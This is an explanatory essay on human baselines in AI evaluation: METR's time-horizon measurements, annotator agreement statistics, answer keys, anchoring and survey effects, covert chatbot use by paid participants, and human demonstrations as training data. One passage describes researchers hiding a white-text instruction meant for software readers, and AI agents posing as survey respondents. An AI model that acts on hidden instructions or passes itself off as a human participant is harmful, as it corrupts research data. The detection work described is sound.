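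A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group publishes its measurements, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent's success rate of one half is an average over tasks of that length, and its rate on individual tasks varies. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. So a manager who knows only that a job takes a person two hours can't tell whether GPT-5 would solve it always, sometimes or never.

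The formula depends only on the ratio of h to t. If METR had recorded half the true human time for every task, all the horizons would be half as long, but they would still double every seven months. An error in the human times changes the trend only if it affects long tasks differently from short ones.

### Failed runs and averages

Suppose four people each have eight hours to attempt a task. One finishes in one hour, another finishes in four, and the other two run out of time.

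| Summary | Task length |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the successes (METR's method) | 2 hours |
| Arithmetic mean of the successes | 2.5 hours |
| Geometric mean, counting each failure as 8 hours | 4 hours |

The choice between the two kinds of mean matters less. People's times differ several-fold, so one slow person raises the arithmetic mean a lot, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR's Thomas Kwa put the difference at about 25% in the real data, the same as in this example.

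Dropping the failures can matter more. Even the four hours in the last row is too low if the two stuck people would have finished eventually, because each would have needed more than eight hours. Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. With this method, a failure after eight hours would count as evidence that the task takes longer than eight hours.

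METR dropped failed attempts anyway, for two reasons. It had too few runs per task to estimate how people's success grows with time, and many failures seemed to have causes that don't apply to agents, such as a baseliner lacking expertise, being interrupted or getting bored. The pay scheme made this worse because people who doubted they could finish a task earned more by guessing quickly and moving on. If someone quits after ten minutes for that reason, the attempt shows only that the task would have taken them more than ten minutes. Survival analysis doesn't completely fix this, because in its usual form it assumes that people who stop would have taken about as long as those who carry on. The people who gave up would probably have taken the longest.

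Leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter and agents therefore look weaker. Kwa and colleagues accept this, and expect the bias to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half the baseliners succeeded. If so, progress has been faster than their trend shows. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis of METR's data, found that accounting for failed runs raises horizons by 28–47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make hard tasks look too short compared with easy ones and so could change the trend.

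### The baseliners' own horizon

The same calculation works for people: plot the baseliners' successes and failures against task length, and find the length at which half of them succeed. Kwa and colleagues got about 1.5 hours, though one might expect around eight, since METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. By that measure, o3, at 110 minutes, had already overtaken the professionals whose work was timed.

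Kwa and colleagues think that 1.5 hours is artificially low and not directly comparable with the models' horizons, because the incentives meant a person could gain by abandoning a hard task, while an agent has nothing else to do. This is plausible, but the argument depends on what share of the failures came from people giving up, which they describe only as "substantial".

A critic could instead read the figure as a sign that many of these professionals couldn't do the longer tasks in the time they had. If so, a "four-hour task" is one that took four hours for the minority who finished it, and an agent with a four-hour horizon is much better than a typical baseliner given four hours. The lengths of the longest tasks would also be based on the times of a few people who may have been unusually fast or happened to know the subject.

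Dropping the failures does little harm if incentives explain nearly all of them, but if incentives explain only half, METR's horizons understate what agents can do compared with the people it hired. Researchers could test this by paying baseliners by the hour, with a large bonus for success however long it takes, and seeing whether more of them finish the long tasks.

### Which people set the clock

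METR also tried the method on its own work. It took a handful of issues, which are requests for fixes or changes, from one of its code repositories, and compared how long they took the employees who maintain that code and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Adding simple comments to ten Python files took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. Another issue took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before METR could use it. The contractors often didn't know the tools or statistical methods that the code relied on.

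So the comment-writing issue could count as a five-minute task or a 93-minute one. The agents' results fit the longer time better. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 never fully succeeded in about 30 combined attempts, which would be strange for a five-minute task. METR therefore describes its horizons in terms of what a new hire or a freelancer could do, and thinks its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take in their own job.

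If the same ratio held for METR's test tasks, a four-hour task would take someone who knew the project between 13 and 48 minutes. The ratio for METR's tasks is probably smaller, because METR designs them to need little background, whereas these issues came out of ordinary work. Also, only four of the issues have times for both groups.

This kind of mismatch can also distort the trend. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real issues from open-source projects, and its annotators sorted them by how long they would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR's own baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues from the "less than 15 minutes" group. They took two to three hours on two issues from the one-to-four-hour group, as expected. So the annotators' times were too short for METR's purposes mainly on easy issues, which made the weaker models look weaker than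 they were and progress look faster. Using the annotators' times, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024.

### Whether human time measures difficulty for a machine

Across METR's whole set of tasks, the time people take is a good guide to difficulty. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of that time accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rate. But the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, and over such a range almost any measure of a task's size would predict success fairly well.

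Human time predicts difficulty for AI less well over narrower ranges. Nguyen and Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) estimated how hard each of 228 METR tasks was for 26 AI systems, then compared this difficulty with human time. Between two and 30 minutes the relationship is nearly flat, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases cover the same distance on METR's chart.

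The way METR times people may be part of the reason. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human runs and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Reading time could therefore account for much of the difference between a three-minute task and a ten-minute one.

This is a bigger problem for the unit than for the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also gave each AI system an ability score, as an exam board might, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. So the chart seems to track a real improvement in ability, even where "minutes of human work" isn't quite the right label.

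Sometimes a change that makes a task take people longer makes an agent more likely to succeed. METR took a task about finding a fact in a collection of documents and made it messier by giving the files and folders meaningless names. The time people took rose from 24 minutes to 53, while o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. The new instructions were only to look through the documents, so o1 searched more widely. This is a single task, but it shows that an obstacle for a person can be irrelevant to a model.

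Outside software, human time can be a much poorer guide. Kwa reported in January 2026 that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because agents perceived the screen badly. Human time is a poor measure if longer tasks in a field aren't reliably harder, but a short horizon alone doesn't make it one. METR found only a weak link between human time and success in understanding videos, and Matthias Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 for a broad range of paid work, as Nguyen and Fithian note. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which ought to reflect the hours involved, did not correlate with a model's success on it.

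The formula still produces a horizon in such cases, but β is close to zero and the horizon means little. With β = 0.1, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of about a hundredth of a second.

### Tasks too long to time

As agents improved, METR needed longer tasks, which are the hardest to time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the other 26 had estimates. The new selection of tasks also changed the results. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

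In March 2026 METR's Alexander Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. Errors like these tend to inflate the top of the scale, because tasks whose labels are too long are overrepresented among those with the longest labels. On long tasks, this pushes in the opposite direction from the bias caused by dropping failed runs.

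Barry recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in METR's measurements at the time, in several ways:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks, corrected for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

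The 9-hour figure looks odd because giving a model extra successes lowers its horizon. Opus 4.6 failed a few very easy tasks, and fitting those failures requires a shallower curve overall, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. There are no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little constrains the curve at that end. The correction for errors is also very uncertain, and Barry says he can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

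All five figures fall within the model's 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as given in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The LessWrong author shash42 had made a related criticism in *How to game the METR plot* in December 2025: only 14 tasks were then in the range that mattered for leading models, so solving one or two more could lengthen a horizon considerably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

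More human runs would help, but they are expensive. Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours and put the cost of a skilled engineer at $143.61 an hour. At that rate, four attempts at a single month-long task would cost about $96,000, and if half of them failed, METR would have only two completion times to average. A person often has to judge whether an attempt at a realistic long task succeeded, which adds to the cost. Kwa also points out that people usually do months-long projects with colleagues and feedback from a manager, while METR's tasks involve neither, so it isn't clear what a person working alone on such a task would be a baseline for.

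METR's most recent update is from November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' abilities in AI research are growing fast but becoming harder to measure. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. At the top of its scale, METR is therefore relying more on informed guesses about how long people would take and less on timing them.

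The update also includes open-ended tasks where the result depends on people's judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems and METR's researchers scored them. They found none of the designs useful, but rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

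## Disagreement, error and bias in human answers

METR's newest tasks depend on people's judgement, as do ordinary tests, because somebody had to write the stored solutions. People's answers can be wrong, or differ, for several reasons. Suppose five people have to decide whether a message to an online shop is a complaint.

- One of them misreads the message or clicks the wrong button. This is a random slip.
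- The message is sarcastic and all five take it literally. This is a shared bias.
- The message cites a consumer law that none of the five has heard of, so they don't recognise it as a formal demand for a refund. They lack knowledge.
- The message reads "My parcel was on time this time". Three people see a complaint, two see praise, and neither group is wrong. The question has no single right answer.

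Disagreement, error and bias call for different remedies, but they are hard to tell apart in the data. When five people split 4–1 on a question, the cause could be a slip or a real difference of opinion. When all five agree, they could be right or they could all have made the same mistake.

| Problem | More people | More time | Better instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Help a lot | Helps | Help a little |
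| Shared bias | Don't help, and can hurt | Helps if the bias comes from haste | Help if they warn of the trap |
| Lack of knowledge | Help only if some of them know | Helps only if people can look things up | Rarely help |
| No single right answer | Show how opinion divides | Rarely helps | Can produce agreement by narrowing the question |

If people are independently right 80% of the time on yes-or-no items, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of nine 98%. But if an item misleads 70% of people, a majority of nine is right only 10% of the time, compared with 30% for a single person.

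*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay on learning human values by asking people questions, predicts that direct answers will mostly reflect fast, intuitive judgement. More time for thought could correct some of that, but it helps less when someone who knows neither medicine nor law has to judge whether an injury amounts to malpractice. The essay also predicts that people would still disagree about whether some actions are good or bad even if they had all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time.

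Instructions can remove a disagreement by changing the question. If the shop asks whether the customer wants something done, all five people may answer "no" for the message about the parcel, but they still haven't agreed on whether it is a complaint.

Giving people the same item twice can reveal slips. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) did this with people labelling the sentiment of social media posts. In three of its four datasets built for particular applications, people agreed with themselves more than with each other. In the fourth, they agreed with themselves less, because many of the Spanish labels were of low quality. Somebody who contradicts their own earlier answer has probably slipped or found the item a close call. If two people each stick to their answers and still differ, slips are a less likely explanation. Repeating items does not reveal a shared bias,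 since biased people can be consistent.

Disagreement with a test's stored answers is also ambiguous, because either the people or the stored answers may be wrong. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people items from nine tests of social and moral judgement, humour and similar abilities. On average, people's answers matched the stored ones only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they matched 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. One remark was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The stored answer is "unsupportive", but people rated it 69 on average, on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive. That stored answer looks wrong, or at least far too definite. Ying and colleagues chose tests of subjective abilities, so the 69.7% average is weak evidence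 about tests in general. Some of their items, such as those about what a character in a story believes, also have right answers that people can miss.

### Kappa: agreement beyond chance

Two people who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree even if they never read the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, based on how often each person chooses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

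Suppose two people label 100 items "yes" or "no", agree on 80, and each say "yes" 70 times. By chance, both would say "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and "no" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the expected chance agreement is p_e = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Then κ = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52, which means they achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

The result depends heavily on how common each answer is:

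| Times each person says "yes" | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 70 of 100 | 80% | 58% | 0.52 |
| 90 of 100 | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

In the last row, the two people never say "no" to the same item, so there is no sign that they mean the same thing by "no". But kappa can also be low because very few of the items are of one kind. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated tests, three people gave each item one of two labels. Pairs of them agreed 89% of the time, but Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two people, was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. Those figures imply that one label made up about 92% of all the labels given. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such imbalance, was 0.88.

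Neither 89% nor 0.25 is much use alone. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, recommends reporting confidence intervals and looking at where people disagree. A table of each person's answers would have shown the problem in both cases. No measure of agreement can show whether people are right. Five people who all miss the sarcasm still have a kappa of 1 if they agree on everything else.

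### Does agreement between people cap a machine's score?

A machine can agree with people more than they agree with each other. This contradicts the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, which was that agreement between people approximates an upper bound on how well a machine can do.

Suppose two people are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no items, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which is 68% of the time. A machine that is right 95% of the time, also with independent errors, agrees with each person 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77). That is nine points more often than the two people agree with each other, so agreement between people does not cap a machine's agreement with a person.

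There is a real limit, but it lies elsewhere. Even a machine that is always right can score only 80% if one of these people supplies the answer key, because the key is wrong on the other 20% of items. Better keys raise the limit:

| Answer key | Machine that is always right | Machine right 95% of the time | New person right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 80% | 77% | 68% |
| Majority of three people | 90% | 86% | 74% |
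| Majority of nine people | 98% | 93% | 79% |
| True answers | 100% | 95% | 80% |

An inaccurate answer key lowers everyone's score and shrinks the differences between scores. The machine's true lead over the person is 15 points, but with a key written by one person, the measured lead is nine.

A machine can exceed even the limit in the second column if it copies the errors in the answer key. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) tested models that classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity as normal or abnormal. On one widely used dataset, the models scored above the usual level of agreement between experts. A single team of experts had labelled that dataset, and the study's explanation is that a model can learn one team's way of judging. The scores therefore don't establish that the models are better at recognising abnormal recordings than experts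 are.

On questions without a right answer, a machine can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, just by giving the most common answer. If 70% of people answer "yes" to each item and 30% answer "no", two people picked at random agree 58% of the time. A machine that always says "yes" agrees with a random person 70% of the time.

Shared bias has the opposite effect. If two people make the same mistakes on 20% of items and are right on the rest, they agree on every item. A machine that is always right agrees with them on only 80% of items, so it looks worse than either person when judged by agreement.

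### The alternative annotator test

When a panel's majority vote serves as the answer key, the panel's own members have an advantage. If three people are each right 80% of the time, each agrees with the majority 84% of the time, because their own vote helped decide it. An equally accurate outsider agrees with it only 74% of the time. A model that is right 95% of the time would score 86%, barely above a panel member's 84%.

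Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, remove this advantage by leaving out one person at a time. Their test is for labelling and rating jobs where a model could take a person's place and no answer key exists. It works like this:

1. At least three people and the machine label the same items. Between 50 and 100 are usually enough.
2. The researcher sets one person aside, say Ann, and checks for each item how many of the others gave the same label as Ann and how many gave the same label as the machine.
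3. Whichever of the two matches more of the others gets a point for that item. If they tie, both get one.
4. The researcher compares the shares of items on which Ann and the machine got a point, after subtracting a margin from Ann's share because human labels cost more. The suggested margin is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.2 for experts. The machine beats Ann if its share is still higher by more than chance would explain.
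5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The machine passes if it beats at least half of them.

For example, suppose that over 100 items the machine matches the others better on 15, Ann does on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the machine's share is 0.80 and Ann's is 0.85. If Ann is an expert, the test lowers her share to 0.65, and the machine clearly beats her. If she is a crowd worker, the test lowers it only to 0.75, and the machine's lead could be due to chance. The same answers can therefore pass against an expert and fail against a crowd worker. A machine that passes is good enough for its price but may still be worse than the person.

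Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. But with a margin below 0.05, all the models they examined failed on every dataset but one, while nearly all passed with a margin above 0.3. Results also varied within a single task. When the models rated images of skin lesions, all passed on colour features but struggled with shape features.

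Those models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including recent ones, on 20 datasets. Their version doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human answers per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by up to a tenth. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 95 when each could use its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. There were four datasets on which no model passed, including one about loneliness where people agreed with each other very closely.

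In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement was higher with the machine on the panel than without it. Omar and colleagues take this as a sign that the machine is a better choice than another person from the same pool. It may be, but a machine that just gives the most typical answer would also raise agreement. One of their datasets, a set of photographs whose true labels are known, can help separate the two explanations. On it, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. However, people were right 94% of the time on those photographs, so they made few errors that could be shared.

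If people share a bias, both tests favour machines that share it. Suppose 30% of the messages to the shop are sarcastic, and three people take them all literally but are otherwise right. Whichever person the researcher leaves out will match the other two on every message. A machine that understands sarcasm matches them on 70% and fails, while one that misses it passes. Calderon and colleagues prove that no machine can do better on their test for labels than one that copies the majority vote. When Omar and colleagues simulated one kind of shared bias, fewer than 5% of machines less accurate than the people passed. But they also say that the test cannot detect errors that people and the machine share. Finding those errors takes outside evidence, such as a true outcome or a better-informed expert.

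Uneven labels can also hide a weak correlation between a model's ratings and people's. In one dataset of text summaries, people gave the top mark for consistency 89% of the time. A small model, Mistral-v3, also gave mostly top marks and passed the test for consistency, although its ratings across the dataset barely correlated with people's (0.12). Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to rare labels in such cases.

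When people disagree because there is no single right answer, an overall pass can hide whose answers the model matches. Omar and colleagues used a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, with the raters grouped by age, education, gender and race into 13 groups. Four models passed when compared with all the raters together, but only one of them passed in every group. The other three failed when compared with Latinx raters.

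Researchers can use a machine for most of the job and correct its results statistically with a small sample of human answers.

### Anchoring, fatigue, wording and order

People's answers also depend on how and when they are asked. In ICE's augmented mode, the model's reply is already on the screen as the default when a person answers. The best-known risk of this is anchoring, where people's answers shift toward one they have already seen.

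In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale while seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
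|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

If someone as suggestible as the inexperienced radiologists worked in augmented mode with a model that is right 90% of the time, they would be right on only 20% of the items the model gets wrong, where a human answer is most valuable. Their overall accuracy would still be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, which doesn't look alarming. The effect may be weaker or stronger outside radiology. A team can measure it in its own program by showing the default for a random half of the prompts and leaving the rest blank.

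People also make more mistakes as they tire. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the later ones. Watching a dial is duller than most baseline tasks, but labelling hundreds of similar items is nearly as dull. Breaks reduce these mistakes, and giving each person the items in a different random order spreads the rest across the items.

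Wording can reverse which option most people choose. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and another offered a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. In the first group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read the same options described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, and only 22% chose it.

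Question order has a smaller but measurable effect. In 1997 the pollster Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy, and varied which name came first. For Clinton, 50% said yes when his name came first and 57% when it followed Gore's.

More respondents would have made the estimates more precise without removing either effect. Researchers can instead randomize the wording and order and report how much the answers change. If they compare people with a model, they should give the model the same variations.

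### Baseliners who secretly use AI

Participants may also secretly submit a chatbot's answers as their own. A few such people barely change an average. If participants score 50 alone and 80 with a model, and one in ten secretly uses it, the average rises to 53. The effect can be larger when a baseline uses only the best attempt at each task, as TasteVal does with about three experts per task. If one in ten participants cheats, 27% of groups of three will include at least one cheater, whose attempt may well be the best.

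In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, used a language model to summarise texts. Chatbots have since become far more common, but newer evidence shows large differences between platforms and tasks rather than a simple rise.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes and flagged people who both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Both groups had approval rates above 98% from earlier jobs, so requiring a high approval rate did not keep such participants out.

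Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence of how often online workers use AI to complete studies, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1.0% of the submissions, and this share did not detectably increase over time. About 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

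That is reassuring for short surveys but less so for baselines. Sehgal and colleagues left out studies longer than two hours, and AI use was more common in longer and better-paid studies. A baseline task can be both long and well paid, such as eight hours of programming with a bonus for success. They also measured only ChatGPT use, although three quarters of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. But they studied only regular ChatGPT users, who probably use it more than the average worker.

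Workers risk little by using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same rate as for other submissions. They approved all 60 of the assisted submissions for which the instructions clearly banned AI.

Some participants may be AI agents, which can now open a survey in a browser and fill it in. Sehgal and colleagues cite *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) for an estimate that agents make up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants on each of seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since careless people can also fail such tests. Whether the failures come from AI or carelessness, a 41% failure rate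 is a problem for anyone recruiting from that platform.

### What works against covert AI use

Asking people not to use AI costs nothing and may help. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, they flagged none of 50 participants for suspected AI use, compared with four of 50 without the request, though the difference could be due to chance.

Blocking copy and paste worked less well. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, it reduced AI use, but they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. A new problem also appeared, as 29% of the responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. For 14% of responses the keystroke record was missing, probably because participants had disabled the code that recorded it.

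*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text. For the main study, the researchers therefore blocked pasting, ran automatic bot checks, and hid an instruction in white text that normally only software would read. In that study, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, and 1.6% followed the hidden instruction to include the word "hazelnut". A few others passed every check but gave identical nonsensical answers.

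The platforms' detection tools have gaps. Prolific's tool for AI-written text covers only open questions, but about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers. The company added checks for fully automated respondents in February 2026, and its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, promises researchers twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an agent. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a test led by a Prolific researcher in which the checker caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people.

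This is a strong result, but 124 people are too few to show that false alarms are rare enough. The true rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. At that rate, if 1% of 1,000 respondents were agents, the checker would flag ten agents and about 24 innocent people.

Researchers can supervise a baseline with a few dozen participants more closely than a survey. Screen recordings like METR's help, provided participants don't use a second device. Testing people in a supervised room prevents that too, but limits the study to fewer and more local participants. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper approach for online studies, which is to recruit widely for a first study and then invite back only those who gave good data. Since so few workers account for most of the AI use on Prolific, this should remove much of it. It may also remove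 honest people who are careless or find the task hard, and a baseline without them would overstate how well people do.

### Can researchers still recruit people who work without AI?

People who agree to work without AI may not be a representative group. In 2025 METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. It began a larger experiment that August, but reported in February 2026 that the new data were unreliable, mainly because significantly more developers had declined to take part rather than work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would underestimate the gain.

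The effect on a human baseline is harder to predict. People who still agree to work without AI may be better at it than their colleagues because they do it more often, which would make the baseline too strong. Or the busiest and most capable professionals may refuse to spend days working without AI once they have stopped doing so, which would make it too weak. Higher pay helps persuade people to take part. TasteVal's experts accepted limits on their use of AI, but they cost over $9,000 per attempt.

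Researchers could at least ask everyone they invite, including those who decline, how often they use AI at work, and report the answers separately for those who accept and those who decline. If nearly all who accept rarely use AI and nearly all who decline use it daily, the baseline represents a shrinking part of the profession.

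## Human answers as training data

A human run made for a baseline can also help train a model, because the software has already recorded what the person saw and did. A recorded run used this way is called a demonstration. A run of 20 steps becomes 20 training examples. The input of each example is everything the model would have received at that step, including the task, the history so far and the current screen. The target is the person's next action.

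Developers then train the model to produce those actions. For each example, the model assigns a probability p to the person's action, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty, −log p. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is 2.3 when p is 10% and 0.1 when p is 90%. Robotics researchers call this method behaviour cloning, and developers of language models usually call it supervised fine-tuning. It requires people who do the task well but doesn't require a scorer.

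The examples are useful only if the person and the model have the same inputs and actions. Suppose a person looks up an order number on their phone and types it into a form. The number isn't in the recorded input, so the example trains the model to make one up. The model may also be unable to reproduce the person's actions, such as the keystrokes an Inspect baseliner uses to repair a file in their favourite editor. Recording people through the agent's own interface, as Cua does, is safer.

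### WebGPT: people in the model's browser

OpenAI's *WebGPT* is an early case with a language model. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a text browser so that GPT-3 could answer questions by searching the web. The browser had about ten commands, such as searching, following a link, scrolling and quoting a passage. At each step, the model received a written summary of the question and the current page and replied with a command. Once it had collected enough quotations, it wrote an answer that cited them.

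GPT-3 could not use this browser at first because it had not been trained on the commands. People therefore recorded demonstrations in a graphical version with essentially the same information and the same commands. They produced about 6,000, mostly answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". At each step the model had only the summary to work from, while people also remembered the pages they had already read, so some of their recorded clicks probably depended on information that the model did not have.

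WebGPT learned to use the browser from demonstrations, but its best results also depended on raters, who compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. It wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that a second model, trained on these comparisons, ranked highest. Raters preferred the returned answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to those of a version trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time. If preferences combine as chess ratings do, raters would have preferred the demonstration-only version's answers to the demonstrators' about 37% of the time.

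More demonstrations would have closed this gap slowly. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of demonstrations improved the model by the equivalent of a win rate of about 53% against the earlier version. At that rate, matching the demonstrators would take about four doublings, to nearly 100,000 demonstrations, and the gain from each doubling would probably shrink.

### Facebook M: stand-ins who were supposed to become unnecessary

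WebGPT's demonstrators produced training data but did not answer users. In a more ambitious project, Facebook had people answer real users' requests to M, an assistant in its Messenger app. Their answers were supposed to train the software that would take over from them.

Facebook announced M, a personal assistant, in August 2015. The Christian Science Monitor's *Meet M, Facebook's new personal assistant* reported that a few hundred people in San Francisco were testing it, and that it could buy things, have gifts delivered and book restaurants. A team of contractors, whom Facebook called trainers, worked behind it. Accounts of their work differ. MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Big Medium, described a person invisibly taking over when the algorithms could not work out what a user wanted. David Marcus, who ran Messenger, said that the software always drafted a reply first, and that a trainer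 could send it, pick another suggestion or write a new one. This is close to ICE's augmented mode and carries the same risk that people will favour the draft.

The trainers also recorded the steps they took to produce a response, according to Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs*. The plan was to start with simple models after a few thousand examples and move to deep learning after about a million.

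Facebook's M never automated more than 30% of requests, Wired reported, citing one person familiar with the project. Facebook closed it on January 19, 2018, saying it had "learned a lot". Only about 2,000 people in California had access by then, according to Quartz. The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018) attributed the failure to M's reliance on people, which ruled out a larger service.

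The arithmetic supports this explanation. The trainers' workload is proportional to the number of users times the share of requests that the software can't handle. With 2,000 users and 30% automation, the trainers handle the equivalent of all requests from 1,400 users. For the same staff to serve 200,000 users, still a tiny part of Messenger's audience, the software would have to handle 99.3% of requests. Smith (2015) pointed out at the start that M could grow only if the software became good enough to relieve the staff.

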